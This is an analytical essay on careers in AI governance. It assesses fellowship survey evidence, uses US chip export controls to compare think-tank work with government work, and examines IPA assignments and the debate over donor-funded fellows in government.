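In GovAI's first comprehensive alumni survey, reported in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the average respondent thought that the fellowship had brought their career forward by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. In its more recent advert for a research manager, GovAI puts the increase in impact at around 40% and says that about 90% of participants found the fellowship much more valuable for their long-term career than what they would otherwise have done. GovAI doesn't report how many people it surveyed or how many responded.

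The two answers in the first survey are consistent only under certain assumptions. A year is 2.5% of a 40-year career, so starting a year earlier could raise someone's impact by 50% only if the most important decisions about AI are coming very soon. Someone who has three years in the field before those decisions, instead of two, has 50% more time to influence them. Fellows who don't expect the decisions that soon must think that the programme got them a better job or made them better at it.

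Answers like these are weak evidence because nobody can observe the career they didn't have. A former fellow may compare the fellowship with the job they left, forgetting that they would have applied for other things in the meantime. They would also like to believe that the fellowship was worth giving up three months, and perhaps a permanent job. GovAI recommends alumni to outside employers, so unless the survey was anonymous, alumni had a reason to speak well of the fellowship. People whose careers it didn't help are probably also less likely to reply.

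Fellows can also understate GovAI's effect, since they may never learn that its name on their CV got them an interview. On balance the answers are probably too favourable, but it is hard to guess by how much. "Impact" also has no unit, so two people who both answer 40% may mean different things.

Alumni in the first survey also reported that the people they met through GovAI had contributed a lot to their later careers. This result is more believable, because people are more likely to know who told them about a job than what they would be doing otherwise.

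However, contacts can help a fellow much more than they help the field. Suppose a former fellow hears early about a job at the AI Security Institute and gets it. The institute gains only the difference between how well the fellow and the runner-up would do the job, which could be small. So even if every fellow judged perfectly how much the programme helped their own career, adding up their answers would exaggerate what it does for AI governance.

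### Separating selection from training

All these figures also reflect whom the programmes chose, and this selection effect can be large. Suppose that 60 out of 100 GovAI fellows find a longer-term AI governance job within a year. If 45 of the 100 would have found one without the fellowship, it increased the total by 15. The placement rate would still be 60% if the fellowship had made no difference to the total.

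Comparing GovAI's 2023 and 2024 fellows would be a rough test of how much selection explains the alumni's success. GovAI had 670 applicants for about 24 places in 2023 (about 28 per place) and 9,700 for 36 places in 2024 (about 270 per place). If selection explains most of the success, the 2024 fellows should have done noticeably better, and GovAI's database could show whether they did. However, many of the extra applicants may never have been serious candidates, and the job market changed between the two years. With so few fellows, the margin of error on the difference would also be about 26 percentage points.

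Comparing fellows with applicants who only just missed a place, as Thomas-Walters proposed, would be much better. It would estimate the effect on fellows near the cut-off, which may differ from the effect on the average fellow. The strongest applicants probably had other good offers, so the fellowship may have changed their careers less. But a donor deciding whether to pay for another 20 places needs to know the effect near the cut-off, because those places would go to applicants near it.

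Think tank jobs are harder to study this way because there are so few. Even if all ten of CSET's full-time hires in 2023 had been analysts, comparing them with ten runners-up would give a margin of error of about 44 percentage points. Reducing that to 14 points would take ten years of hiring at the same rate. Several think tanks could do it sooner by pooling their results, but they would first have to agree to share information about applicants they had rejected.

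Comparing CSET's student analysts with their Georgetown classmates may be more practical, since the university presumably keeps some record of where graduates of its security studies master's go. If the analysts entered government no more often than classmates who interned elsewhere, the degree and the people it attracts would probably explain their careers better than their time at CSET. If they entered government more often, the result would be harder to interpret, because students who apply to CSET may already have been keener on policy work.

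## How far think-tank work prepares people for government

Career records are evidence of whether think-tank researchers can get government jobs, but not of how well they do them. Nobody seems to have compared the performance of officials from think tanks with that of their colleagues. An outsider can still compare the two kinds of work by looking at what each job requires people to write, and at what officials had to add to a think tank's idea before it could become binding.

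### What each side writes

Think tanks mainly produce reports, opinion articles and briefings, while a government official may go months without writing anything the public will read. People who have worked in Washington policy say that even fairly senior government analysts can spend a lot of time on meeting notes, talking points and speeches for the senior official they serve.

| Document | Main reader | Purpose | Whose view it gives |
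|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank report | Officials, congressional staff, researchers | Find something out and recommend a policy | The authors' |
| Opinion article | People following the news | Win attention for one argument | The author's |
| Think tank briefing | A few officials | Explain findings and answer questions | The researcher's |
| Decision memo | One principal | Get a choice between options | The office's |
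| Talking points | A principal about to speak | Keep the principal accurate and on message | The government's |
| Meeting notes | Colleagues, including absent ones | Record who agreed to what | Everyone's who spoke |
| Rule text | Companies and their lawyers | Set out exactly what the law requires | The department's |
| Comments on another agency's draft | The people who wrote it | Get the wording changed | The commenting agency's |

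Government staff write decision memos, which have no close equivalent in think tanks. A decision memo sets out a choice in a page or two, gives the case for each option, recommends one and records which other offices agree. A think-tank report can recommend tighter controls on a technology and leave the details to someone else, often a memo writer in government, who has to propose which controls, from what date and under which law.

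Briefings are the part of think-tank work most like government work. In 2023 CSET gave about six briefings for every report it published. Junior analysts who help prepare them get practice at anticipating what an official will ask. But a visiting researcher can reply that the study didn't cover a question, whereas an official usually has to give the principal some answer by the deadline.

### A chip paper and a chip rule

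Export controls on advanced AI chips make a good test case, because CSET studied the subject early and the government later acted on it. Export controls require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods abroad. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

CSET's early work was mostly about the machines that make chips. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified photolithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, as a key constraint on China's chipmakers. Only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold the essential machines. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, built on this by proposing that the US, Japan and the Netherlands stop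 selling China the equipment for making advanced chips. Democracies would keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial use, so that Chinese buyers had less reason to turn to Chinese factories. They estimated that the equipment controls would cut China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% after adjusting for quality.

The paper is only nine pages long without references, and a busy reader can learn from it where the bottleneck is, who controls it and what to do. CSET repeated the advice in still shorter form in *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*, which has two recommendations, one about equipment and one about chips. Each is a single sentence naming the allies whose help the US would need.

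The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022. It fills more than 25 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It restricts both equipment and chips, and it departs from CSET's advice in two ways. First, the US acted before its allies had agreed to do the same, although CSET had called a multilateral approach "the only way to create effective controls in this area". Second, the rule required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China, which BIS would normally refuse, whereas Khan and Flynn would have let ordinary commercial customers keep buying.

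The papers may have had most of their influence through the people who wrote and commissioned them. According to BIS's account in *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, BIS started work on the rule in spring 2022. It drew partly on information it had received in January from the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. By about then, Saif Khan was working at the council, on loan from CSET under an arrangement that lets university staff hold temporary federal posts. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was also in the White House. According to a magazine article, *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, Matheny and a colleague, Tarun Chhabra, told the head of BIS over breakfast, about six months before the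 rule came out, that they were planning something big and would need his help.

None of this establishes what Khan contributed. His earlier work as a technology lawyer may have prepared him for writing a regulation as much as his research did.

### What the officials had to add

Officials first needed a law that allowed them to act, and they used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which offered more than one route. One section would have required BIS to publish a proposal and wait for public comments. BIS cited urgency and chose a route that let it enforce the rule first and collect comments until December. It told GAO that it wanted to prevent stockpiling, since Chinese companies could have used months of notice to buy up chips. An analyst can write an excellent report on chips without learning that this choice exists.

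Next they needed definitions that a company could apply and an inspector could check. Khan and Flynn could trust readers to understand what they meant by "state-of-the-art" chips, but BIS had to set a numerical limit. It multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. A chip reaches the limit with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The rule covered such a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. To make this easy to check, BIS used the highest figures that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

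A clear threshold is also easy to stay just below. The rule applied only to chips that passed both limits, so a designer could avoid it by lowering either number. GAO reports that some companies redesigned chips to perform slightly below the thresholds, and BIS revised the rule in October 2023. The definitions for equipment were even more detailed. A new entry on the control list describes 11 kinds of machine that deposit thin layers of material on a chip, and it defines one of them partly by its ability to keep the silicon between 100 and 500 degrees Celsius.

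Other departments had to agree as well. The White House's budget office sent the draft to six of them for review, and experts at the Energy Department advised on the technology. The rule also tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements. A committee of several departments controls that list and must be unanimous to change an existing entry, so any voting member could have blocked this part of the rule. The White House and the Commerce Department also disagreed about the rule's scope. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, remembers the White House pushing to restrict more items and his department wanting a narrower approach, according to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*.

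Officials in other departments who review export licences told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed conditions after everyone had agreed on them, without consulting the other departments. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or clashed with its standard terms. Either way, a junior official who had kept good notes of the original meeting would be useful to both sides.

Getting allies to join was harder. Estevez said in late October 2022 that BIS had felt it needed to issue the rule then for national security reasons, while talks with allies continued (JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*). A researcher can be right to recommend joint controls, but Estevez had to decide what to do in a month when they were not available.

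Finally, companies wanted answers about the new controls. Just after the release, lawyers at ArentFox Schiff predicted "total chaos for a while" in *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022), and joked that they now knew why BIS's regulation writers had been so hard to reach. BIS had tried to limit the disruption by letting goods already on their way to China continue, and by giving companies that assembled or tested chips there for customers elsewhere a temporary licence until April 2023. It also held a public briefing on the day the controls were formally published.

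GAO analysed 145 public comments on this rule and its two successors. In them, companies asked, for example, whether a household appliance counted as a "computer", and complained that two engineers could read the same passage in completely different ways. BIS published answers to common questions, explained that it had not meant to cover equipment such as internet routers, and later simplified the calculation of a chip's performance.

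BIS also had to estimate how much paperwork it was creating. It expected 1,700 more licence applications a year at 29.4 minutes each, or about 830 hours a year across all companies. That can't include much of the time companies spent working out what the rule meant, since some had to hire outside lawyers. Khan and Flynn's estimate of China's lost capacity is far more interesting, but an official may have to produce both kinds of number.

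Think tanks returned to the subject once the rule was out. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) explained the policy to outsiders in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, and Estevez discussed it at a public event 20 days after the release (CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022)). BIS, meanwhile, had to keep the rule up to date. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls of 2022 to 2024, describes a "continuous churn of updates". Companies have to obey a rule even when it is outdated, whereas a report that is out of date after two years does little harm.

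Several officials shared this work. BIS has a team that drafts regulations, lawyers who check its legal authority, and engineers it can consult at the Energy Department. A former CSET analyst who joined such a group could start by contributing knowledge of the chip industry and learn the rest from colleagues. The analyst would be useful sooner if they already knew what the lawyers would ask.

### Which skills carry over

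The chip rule and the job adverts together suggest a rough sorting of skills. This sorting is a judgement based on comparing tasks, since no study seems to have followed analysts into government and tested them.

| Skill | Does it carry over? | What remains to learn in government |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Yes | How to keep it current with little time to read |
| Short, clear writing | Yes | House formats, and how little detail a principal wants |
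| Staff support for a principal | Yes | Stricter rules on records and secrecy |
| Process knowledge | In part | Who will object in private, and what would satisfy them |
| Data analysis | In part | Working faster, with confidential data |
| Clearing a text | No | Nearly everything |
| Negotiating for an agency | No | Nearly everything |
| Managing government contracts | No | Procurement law; budgeting experience helps a little |
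| Acting on a decision one opposes | No | Nearly everything |

The administrative side of a CNAS assistant's job is better preparation for staff support in government than it looks. Preparing a senior fellow's trip and writing up the meetings teaches a researcher little, but a junior official may do much the same for an assistant secretary in the first week.

Think tank staff learn a good deal about who decides what in government and when. Daniel Drezner, an academic who has also held part-time think tank posts, writes in *The Ideas Industry* that their advantage over academics has been the "informal scuttlebutt" of Washington. He could not recall ever knowing more than they did about where a particular issue stood. This is one person's experience, and it compares think tanks with universities, not with government offices.

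Outsiders can read in the Federal Register which departments sit on the Entity List committee. They have much more difficulty finding out that one of those departments will oppose a change because of an unrelated dispute last spring, or that it would settle for a six-month delay. Analysts who talk regularly to officials hear some of this, usually after the decision.

Clearing a text means getting every office with a stake in it to accept the wording. This resembles a think tank's review process, but a government drafter often can't reject a suggestion, even with good reasons. Many people commented on *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET's study of Chinese military contracts, and its authors could presumably reject most of the suggestions if they had good reasons. If the State Department insists on a different verb in a rule, the drafter has to accept it, find a third verb, or ask a superior to take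 up the argument with State. According to GAO, a dispute between departments about an export licence can rise through an operating committee and two higher stages to the president, though few people want to be responsible for taking it that far.

Acting on a decision one opposes may be the hardest change for a researcher. 80,000 Hours points out that all White House staff have to advance the administration's policies, including ones they disagree with. For example, the Trump administration rolled back the broad chip controls in 2025, so an official who had helped design them and wanted to stay might have had to help dismantle them. A CSET analyst who disagreed with the change could publish an article against it the same week.

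There is some of this pressure at think tanks too. Drezner recalls a think tank boss who knew what conclusion he wanted from a report and seemed to be working backwards from it. Researchers should resist this, but those heading into government benefit from experiencing it early and learning which changes they can accept.

### Living on what one already knows

The best argument for training in a think tank is that government work leaves little time to learn a subject. A former State Department official who had worked on policy planning concluded that "no one was learning anything once they got into the government". For as long as they stayed, officials relied on the knowledge they had brought with them.

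Melissa Flagg, a deputy assistant secretary of defense responsible for research and later a senior fellow at CSET, had a similar experience. At the Pentagon she had found it "simply impossible" to learn the state of the art in every important technology quickly enough for the knowledge to be useful. At CSET she had more data and analytic help than in her government job. Cindy Martinez, the student analyst who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security, gave much the same reason for going to CSET.

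First-hand accounts from officials who have worked on AI since 2023 are scarce. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, said in a remark quoted by 80,000 Hours that "the pace and character of your workday can change at a moment's notice," with the pressure going from heavy to a level that outsiders can't imagine. On a day like that, officials are unlikely to read a long report on chip packaging, so they rely on what they remember of it or call someone who has read it.

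The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (September 2025) reported that the Trump administration had gutted the National Security Council and other bodies that used to lead export control policy, and that specialist staff were leaving the Commerce Department. Work on a long-term strategy for AI chips had slowed, and tens of thousands of licence applications were waiting. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," one former official said. But current and former officials told the magazine that export controls had taken second place to trade negotiations. More experts might not have helped much if the president had other priorities.

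This testimony needs some discounting because Flagg and Martinez both gave it in a brochure that CSET published about itself. The claim that nobody learns anything in government is surely an exaggeration. People in government may not count it as learning, but they find out how to get a memo cleared and whom to call, which is most of what think tanks can't teach.

Knowledge of AI also goes out of date unusually fast. An official who understood language models well in 2022 but has been too busy to read since would now be wrong about much of what they can do. Knowledge gained in two years at a think tank might stay useful for a decade in a slower field, but in AI the lasting benefits are more likely to be the ability to catch up quickly and a list of people who will explain a new result over the phone. An analyst who has spent two years summarising technical papers for colleagues should have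 both.

### How officials use outside research

Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how governments use research, thought officials seldom read a report and then do what it recommends, though a junior researcher may expect them to. Her paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) distinguishes seven ways of using research. In the problem-solving version, officials need information to make a decision and find a study that supplies it. In the political version, they have already made up their minds and use research to argue for their position. Weiss thought research most often enters policy through what she called enlightenment, in which ideas from many studies gradually change how officials see a problem, often without anyone remembering where the ideas came from. She also warned that oversimplified and mistaken findings spread in the same way.

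The chip controls fit the enlightenment version fairly well. CSET had published more than ten analyses of semiconductor supply chains by early 2022, and reported that it had found "shockingly little" research on their strategic importance when it began. The rule shared CSET's premise that advanced chips and the machines that make them are a security problem, though it did not follow CSET's recommendations closely. The political version may also be true, since officials who already wanted to restrict China would have found CSET's work convenient, and the two are hard to separate from outside. CSET also says its early work laid part of the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chipmaking (CSET). Its *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* had argued that the US should promote its own industry as well as protect it. But an employer's claim about its own influence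 is weak evidence, and when 80,000 Hours looked for research on whether think tanks affect policy, it found only non-committal conclusions.

If Weiss was right, officials seldom need to apply one study in detail. They benefit more from having a sense of what the research on a subject shows overall, and from noticing when a widely repeated number is less certain than it sounds. Building estimates like the one in *Harnessed Lightning* is good practice for spotting such numbers before they get into a principal's speech.

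### What publishing rewards

A think tank job can also teach habits that an official has to drop, such as emphasizing what is new in a proposal because novelty gets reports attention. In government, it often helps to show that an idea has precedents. BIS modelled parts of the 2022 rule on wording already in its regulations, and explained that one new provision worked like those in its other controls. When it later created exceptions for some chip exports, its officials told GAO that these had precedents in exceptions for farm products going to Cuba and for encryption. Familiar wording is also safer for a lawyer checking the text, because companies already know how BIS interprets it.

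Think tanks also reward public visibility, and a junior analyst needs published work to get the next job. In government, a junior official's best work may be writing a paragraph of somebody else's memo or helping to stop a bad idea in a meeting. Someone who has spent two years building a public reputation may find this frustrating and be tempted to argue in public about matters the office wants to settle in private. Old articles can also cause trouble if they criticize a policy the analyst now has to defend.

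How strong these habits become depends on the job. CSET analysts get the most practice at arguing in their own name. RAND assistants work on questions set by clients, and the assistants may never publish. Assistants who write drafts for a senior scholar to sign leave with a thin CV, which makes this the worst arrangement for getting a government job. But the work may prepare them fairly well for one, because it is very close to writing speeches and talking points for a senior official.

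Think tanks could better prepare analysts for government by having them write a two-page memo on the main recommendation of each report they finish. The analyst would have to name the law that permits the policy, define its key term clearly enough for a company to apply, list the departments that must agree, guess why each might refuse, and reply to a likely complaint from industry. A colleague who has worked in government could then correct the memo. The exercise would take perhaps a week, and some analysts would discover that their recommendation needs a law that doesn't exist. They still wouldn't face real opponents, because nobody at the think tank loses money or authority if the memo succeeds.

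## Temporary government posts and the dispute over who pays

An analyst can spend a year or two in a federal agency while staying on a think tank's staff, and meet real opponents there. The usual legal route is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970, which lets agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments, and some nonprofits. CSET has lent at least three researchers to the government this way. Critics object that donors to such think tanks may gain influence over the policies these people write.

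### How an IPA assignment works

Universities are eligible to lend staff, so CSET qualifies as part of Georgetown. The eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* also allows an independent nonprofit to lend staff if one of its principal functions is to provide research, advice, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The borrowing agency checks this itself, using documents such as the nonprofit's bylaws. Federally funded research centres, several of which RAND runs, are also eligible, but ordinary companies are not.

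A person lent to the government must have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the organisation that lends them. That rules out GovAI's seasonal fellows, whose fellowships last only twelve weeks, or 84 days. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, also excludes students in research assistant jobs and similar temporary posts in its guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, so CSET's semester analysts are ineligible too. A RAND research assistant on a three-year contract is harder to classify, because neither the regulation nor the guidance defines a career position at a nonprofit.

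OPM expects the agency's managers to start the process, though an analyst who is available can presumably tell them so. The agency, the think tank and the analyst then sign an agreement on the duties, pay and length of the assignment, and on how the analyst will use the new knowledge afterwards. OPM doesn't have to approve the agreement. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, the analyst can either go "on detail", which means staying on the think tank's payroll, or take a temporary federal appointment.

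| | Detail | Temporary appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal employer | The think tank, for most purposes | The agency |
| Who pays the salary | The think tank; the agency may refund all, some or none of it | The agency, at federal rates |
| If the think tank pays less than the federal minimum for the post | The agency makes up the difference | Not relevant |
| Maximum length | Two years, plus an extension of up to two | The same |

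The Office of Personnel Management advises that whichever side benefits more from a temporary post should pay more of its cost, unless it can't afford to. In a 2022 audit, the Government Accountability Office found that the agencies it reviewed managed their costs by negotiating how much each side paid. A think tank with a large grant can therefore offer an expert for free, which an agency with a tight budget will find hard to refuse.

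Either side can end the assignment at any time, with 30 days' notice if possible. It also ends automatically if the researcher stops working for the think tank. Layoffs at the think tank could therefore end a researcher's government post, even if they had been away from the think tank for a year.

People on assignment must obey many of the ethics laws that apply to federal employees, some of them criminal. They can't work on a matter in which they, their immediate family or the organisation they are connected with has a financial interest. They also can't represent anyone else in dealings with the government or disclose confidential information. Another law forbids outside pay for government work, but the IPA lets a think tank keep paying someone on detail, so the ban presumably applies to any pay beyond that. OPM's summary of the financial-interest rule mentions the employer but not its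 donors, and much of the dispute is about people connected to donors through their employer.

When the assignment ends, the employee should be able to return to the old job or a comparable one. Federal employees assigned to an outside organisation, such as a university, must afterwards serve the government for as long as they were away (U.S. Code). The statute puts no such duty on think tank employees. But OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent appointments to people on assignment, and says the programme "is not to be used as a mechanism to facilitate career changes".

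### CSET's fellowships

CSET uses the IPA for its Public Service Fellowships. Staff nearing the end of their time at the centre can ask CSET to consider them for a year in a federal agency. For an analyst who would soon have left anyway, this is a good way to try government before committing to it.

The timing fits poorly with OPM's guidance that people should return to their employer and use what they learned. CSET gets less in return from someone who goes to the Commerce Department in their last year and never comes back, although it has invited its public service fellows to speak to colleagues on career panels. The agency still gets a year of expert work, and OPM's guidance on career changes advises agencies but does not ban people from later applying for an advertised government job.

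The offices of senators and representatives need a different arrangement because the regulation's list of federal agencies doesn't include them, though it does include the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. CSET therefore ran a separate congressional fellowship, through which Tina Huang, then a research analyst, worked for Jerry McNerney. She later said it was amazing "to see legislation emerge from my work" (CSET). The fellowship may have ended, since CSET doesn't mention it in its current description of staff development.

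Saif Khan worked at the National Security Council on detail, meaning he was on loan and remained a Georgetown employee. He credited CSET with giving him the time and resources for "deep, data-driven research". CSET doesn't say whether the government reimbursed his salary.

Emily Weinstein's path is closer to what a new analyst might hope for. CSET's *Emily S. Weinstein* lists her publications as a research analyst, including trackers of China's talent recruitment programmes and its state science budgets. She also testified to a federal commission about US investment in China's military industries. CSET promoted her to research fellow, a step with few other examples. As a fellow, she wrote more about the rules themselves, including how the US could stop China from renting controlled chips through cloud computing. She then became CSET's Commerce Department Fellow, working on an IPA assignment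 as a senior adviser in the office of the under secretary who heads BIS.

Khan and Weinstein were both above CSET's most junior grade when they went into government, so their cases are weak evidence that an agency would borrow an analyst with two years' experience. Such an analyst might need as much supervision as a new employee and would leave sooner.

### What a year in an agency teaches

A government assignment lets people practice skills that think tank work doesn't teach, such as getting other offices to approve a document or carrying out a decision they argued against. At CSET, Weinstein could write about cloud computing without the Energy Department's permission, but an adviser at the Commerce Department who wants to change a rule has to win over the offices that object.

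People on assignment get less practice at management. They can lead a project and set deadlines for federal staff, but can't rate, discipline or reward them. OPM's written guidance used to be less clear. GAO pointed out in 2022 that it said participants could supervise federal employees but left out the limits that OPM explained to agencies that asked.

With lucky timing, a fellow can follow one rule from first draft to release in a year. The chip rule took BIS only about six months. But a fellow who arrived when that work began would have left before BIS revised the rule in October 2023, and so would have learned how to issue a rule but not seen its flaws emerge from inside the agency. A second year would help, and the law allows one, but CSET's fellowship lasts only a year.

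How much a fellow learns also depends on who is left to teach them. Specialist staff were leaving the Commerce Department in 2025, so a newcomer there may get more responsibility but have their mistakes corrected less often.

### Horizon's placements in government

Horizon, the nonprofit that pays junior fellows to work at think tanks, also places more experienced people in Congress and federal agencies. Its call for the 2027 cohort offers one to two years of funding (Horizon). Junior fellows can't take the government posts. Horizon has added a senior level for people who typically have at least 12 years' experience and may advise senior decision-makers (Binghamton University). A recent graduate who joins Horizon hoping to work in government therefore has to start at a think tank, then either apply again or find a government job without Horizon's help.

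The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows in full-time posts since 2022, according to its early 2026 advert *Senior Program Associate*, and was preparing another 35 for that year, its largest cohort so far. These totals include placements at think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published after August 2025, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as placements in the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and the White House.

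The Examiner attributes all these placements, including those in Congress, to the IPA, which is probably a mistake given the regulation's list of agencies. The 90-day rule may affect how Horizon plans a fellow's year for executive branch placements. Brian O'Neil, a biosecurity graduate, was due to start in June 2025 at the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, before moving to an executive branch post (Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*). Three months there would satisfy the rule if the think tank or Horizon employed him in a position that counted, though the university's profile doesn't give a reason for placing him at the think tank first.

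Some placements lead to jobs. The Examiner describes two fellows who worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at BIS, and who both received offers to continue in government. TechCongress, a separate programme that places technologists in Congress, offers a better guide to the odds. By the end of 2025 it had placed 130 fellows, and 30 had become full-time congressional staff, with five more making the move that year (TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025)). That is 23% or 27%, depending on whether the 30 already include the five. TechCongress placed another 15 fellows for 2026 (TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*).

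Congressional offices have a reason to accept experts they don't have to pay. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is...*, reported that no House member appeared to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI. Personal staff usually cover AI along with several other subjects and rely on committee staff for technical knowledge.

### The case against donor-funded staff

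Politico started the public argument in October 2023 with an article about a "billionaire-backed network" of AI advisers in Washington. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised the article's main finding that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro described this influence as covert. The funding was not entirely secret, since Open Philanthropy had published its founding grant to CSET in 2019 and Horizon's founder discussed Horizon's funding with a trade newspaper (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*). But someone meeting a congressional aide would not necessarily know that a donor was paying the aide.

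Critics often conflate two worries, one about money and one about beliefs. The first arises because Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, was a major early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. The second arises because Open Philanthropy is a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists think AI could cause a catastrophe, and a fellow could act on that belief without caring about Anthropic's share price.

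Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, mostly pressed the first complaint. In July 2024 he wrote to the Commerce and Transportation Departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks. The White House announced in April 2024 that they had met every deadline so far, having hired only 150 people into AI roles. In his letter to Commerce (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz asked who had done the work and suggested it "may be" people on IPA assignments.

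This was a guess, and Cruz himself mentioned other possible answers, such as pausing other projects or giving existing staff more to do. He also claimed that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. His evidence was press reports that Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, were paying for government staff. But a wealthy donor with technology investments isn't a technology company, and an ordinary company can't lend its employees under the IPA. Cruz also named two officials who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but a previous job there doesn't show that anyone outside government was paying them.

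Cruz's complaint about secrecy was better founded. Agencies no longer have to send their IPA agreements to OPM, and OPM's list of organisations with such agreements relies on information from 2010, so outsiders can't count how many people in government a donor's money supports. Cruz asked each agency for names, duties and copies of the agreements by 15 July. Any replies don't seem to be public. In September he asked RAND similar questions about its part in drafting the executive order and about staff who had worked for the government (Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship Agenda* (2024)).

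### The Buchanan documents

The best-documented case is Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Freedom of Information Act records reported in Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Jason Matheny, by then at the White House, recruited Buchanan on an IPA assignment from CSET, Matheny's former think tank. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university monthly.

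Because of the refund, taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work in the White House, even though Open Philanthropy had supplied nearly all of CSET's money. The complaint about who pays applies more strongly to Horizon's placements, because Horizon and its donors pay the fellows' salaries.

The Examiner then connects several events. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around the time that Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports to China. In 2025 Anthropic sent a letter urging the Trump administration to keep export controls. All of this may be true even if the investment had no effect on the policy. Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the 2022 rule, so it shows that the company supported the controls but is not evidence that the company caused them. The Examiner acknowledges that links to CSET don't mean CSET's donors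 dictated anyone's opinions.

Buchanan replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule, and that while in the White House he took orders only from the president and the president's senior aides. He added that President Trump had also used the IPA to hire AI experts. The Examiner asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but printed none, and neither article quotes a response from Open Philanthropy.

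Buchanan's reply addresses the accusation that he broke the rules, but critics can accept it and still object to the rules themselves. If the law on financial interests covers Georgetown's interests but not those of its donors, he could follow it while working on a policy that affected a major donor's investment. Extending the law to donors would close this gap, but it would also make recruiting from universities much harder, since a large university has thousands of donors and most of its staff have no idea what those donors own. Covering only large donors, such as those who supply more than a quarter of a centre's budget, would be easier to apply.

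### Influence without instructions

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made the same kind of objection to Horizon, calling it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to be "inserting its staffers into Congress" to work on new AI laws. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum", and that the host decides what a fellow works on. It says it doesn't screen applicants for their views.

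The host's control is a real safeguard, because a senator can ignore a fellow's advice or dismiss the fellow. The spread across both parties also fits Horizon's account. Its point about having many donors is weaker, because Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, supplied about 39% of the grants that Grantable lists for 2022 to 2024, and donations through charitable accounts make up most of the rest.

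No public document shows a donor telling a fellow what to recommend, but donors may be able to influence policy without doing so. By paying for experts on AI and biotechnology rather than housing, a foundation makes it easier for Congress to work on the risks the foundation cares about. It may also attract applicants who share its concerns, even if nobody screens for them. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published criticism of predictions of an AI catastrophe. That counts against the fellows being a disciplined network, but one person's impression can't show what most fellows think.

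Senator Jim Banks's case shows how hard it is to trace influence. His office hosted a Horizon fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to write it. Even if the fellow drafted every line, Banks may have asked for that bill. Determining the fellow's influence would require knowing what Banks would have done with a different adviser, or with none.

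Publishing who the fellows are would be much easier. A list of every outside-funded person in government, with their host, funder and dates, would let reporters check whether fellows are concentrated on particular bills. It would also protect fellows from suspicion that they are hiding something.

### Rules and access since 2025

The legal route is still open. The IPA regulation in force in June 2026 lists no amendment since 2012, and in summer 2026 Horizon was still recruiting for both the executive branch and Congress. Neither fact shows how willing agencies are to sign new agreements. CSET named only one person on a government placement in July 2026, but it may never have had many at once.

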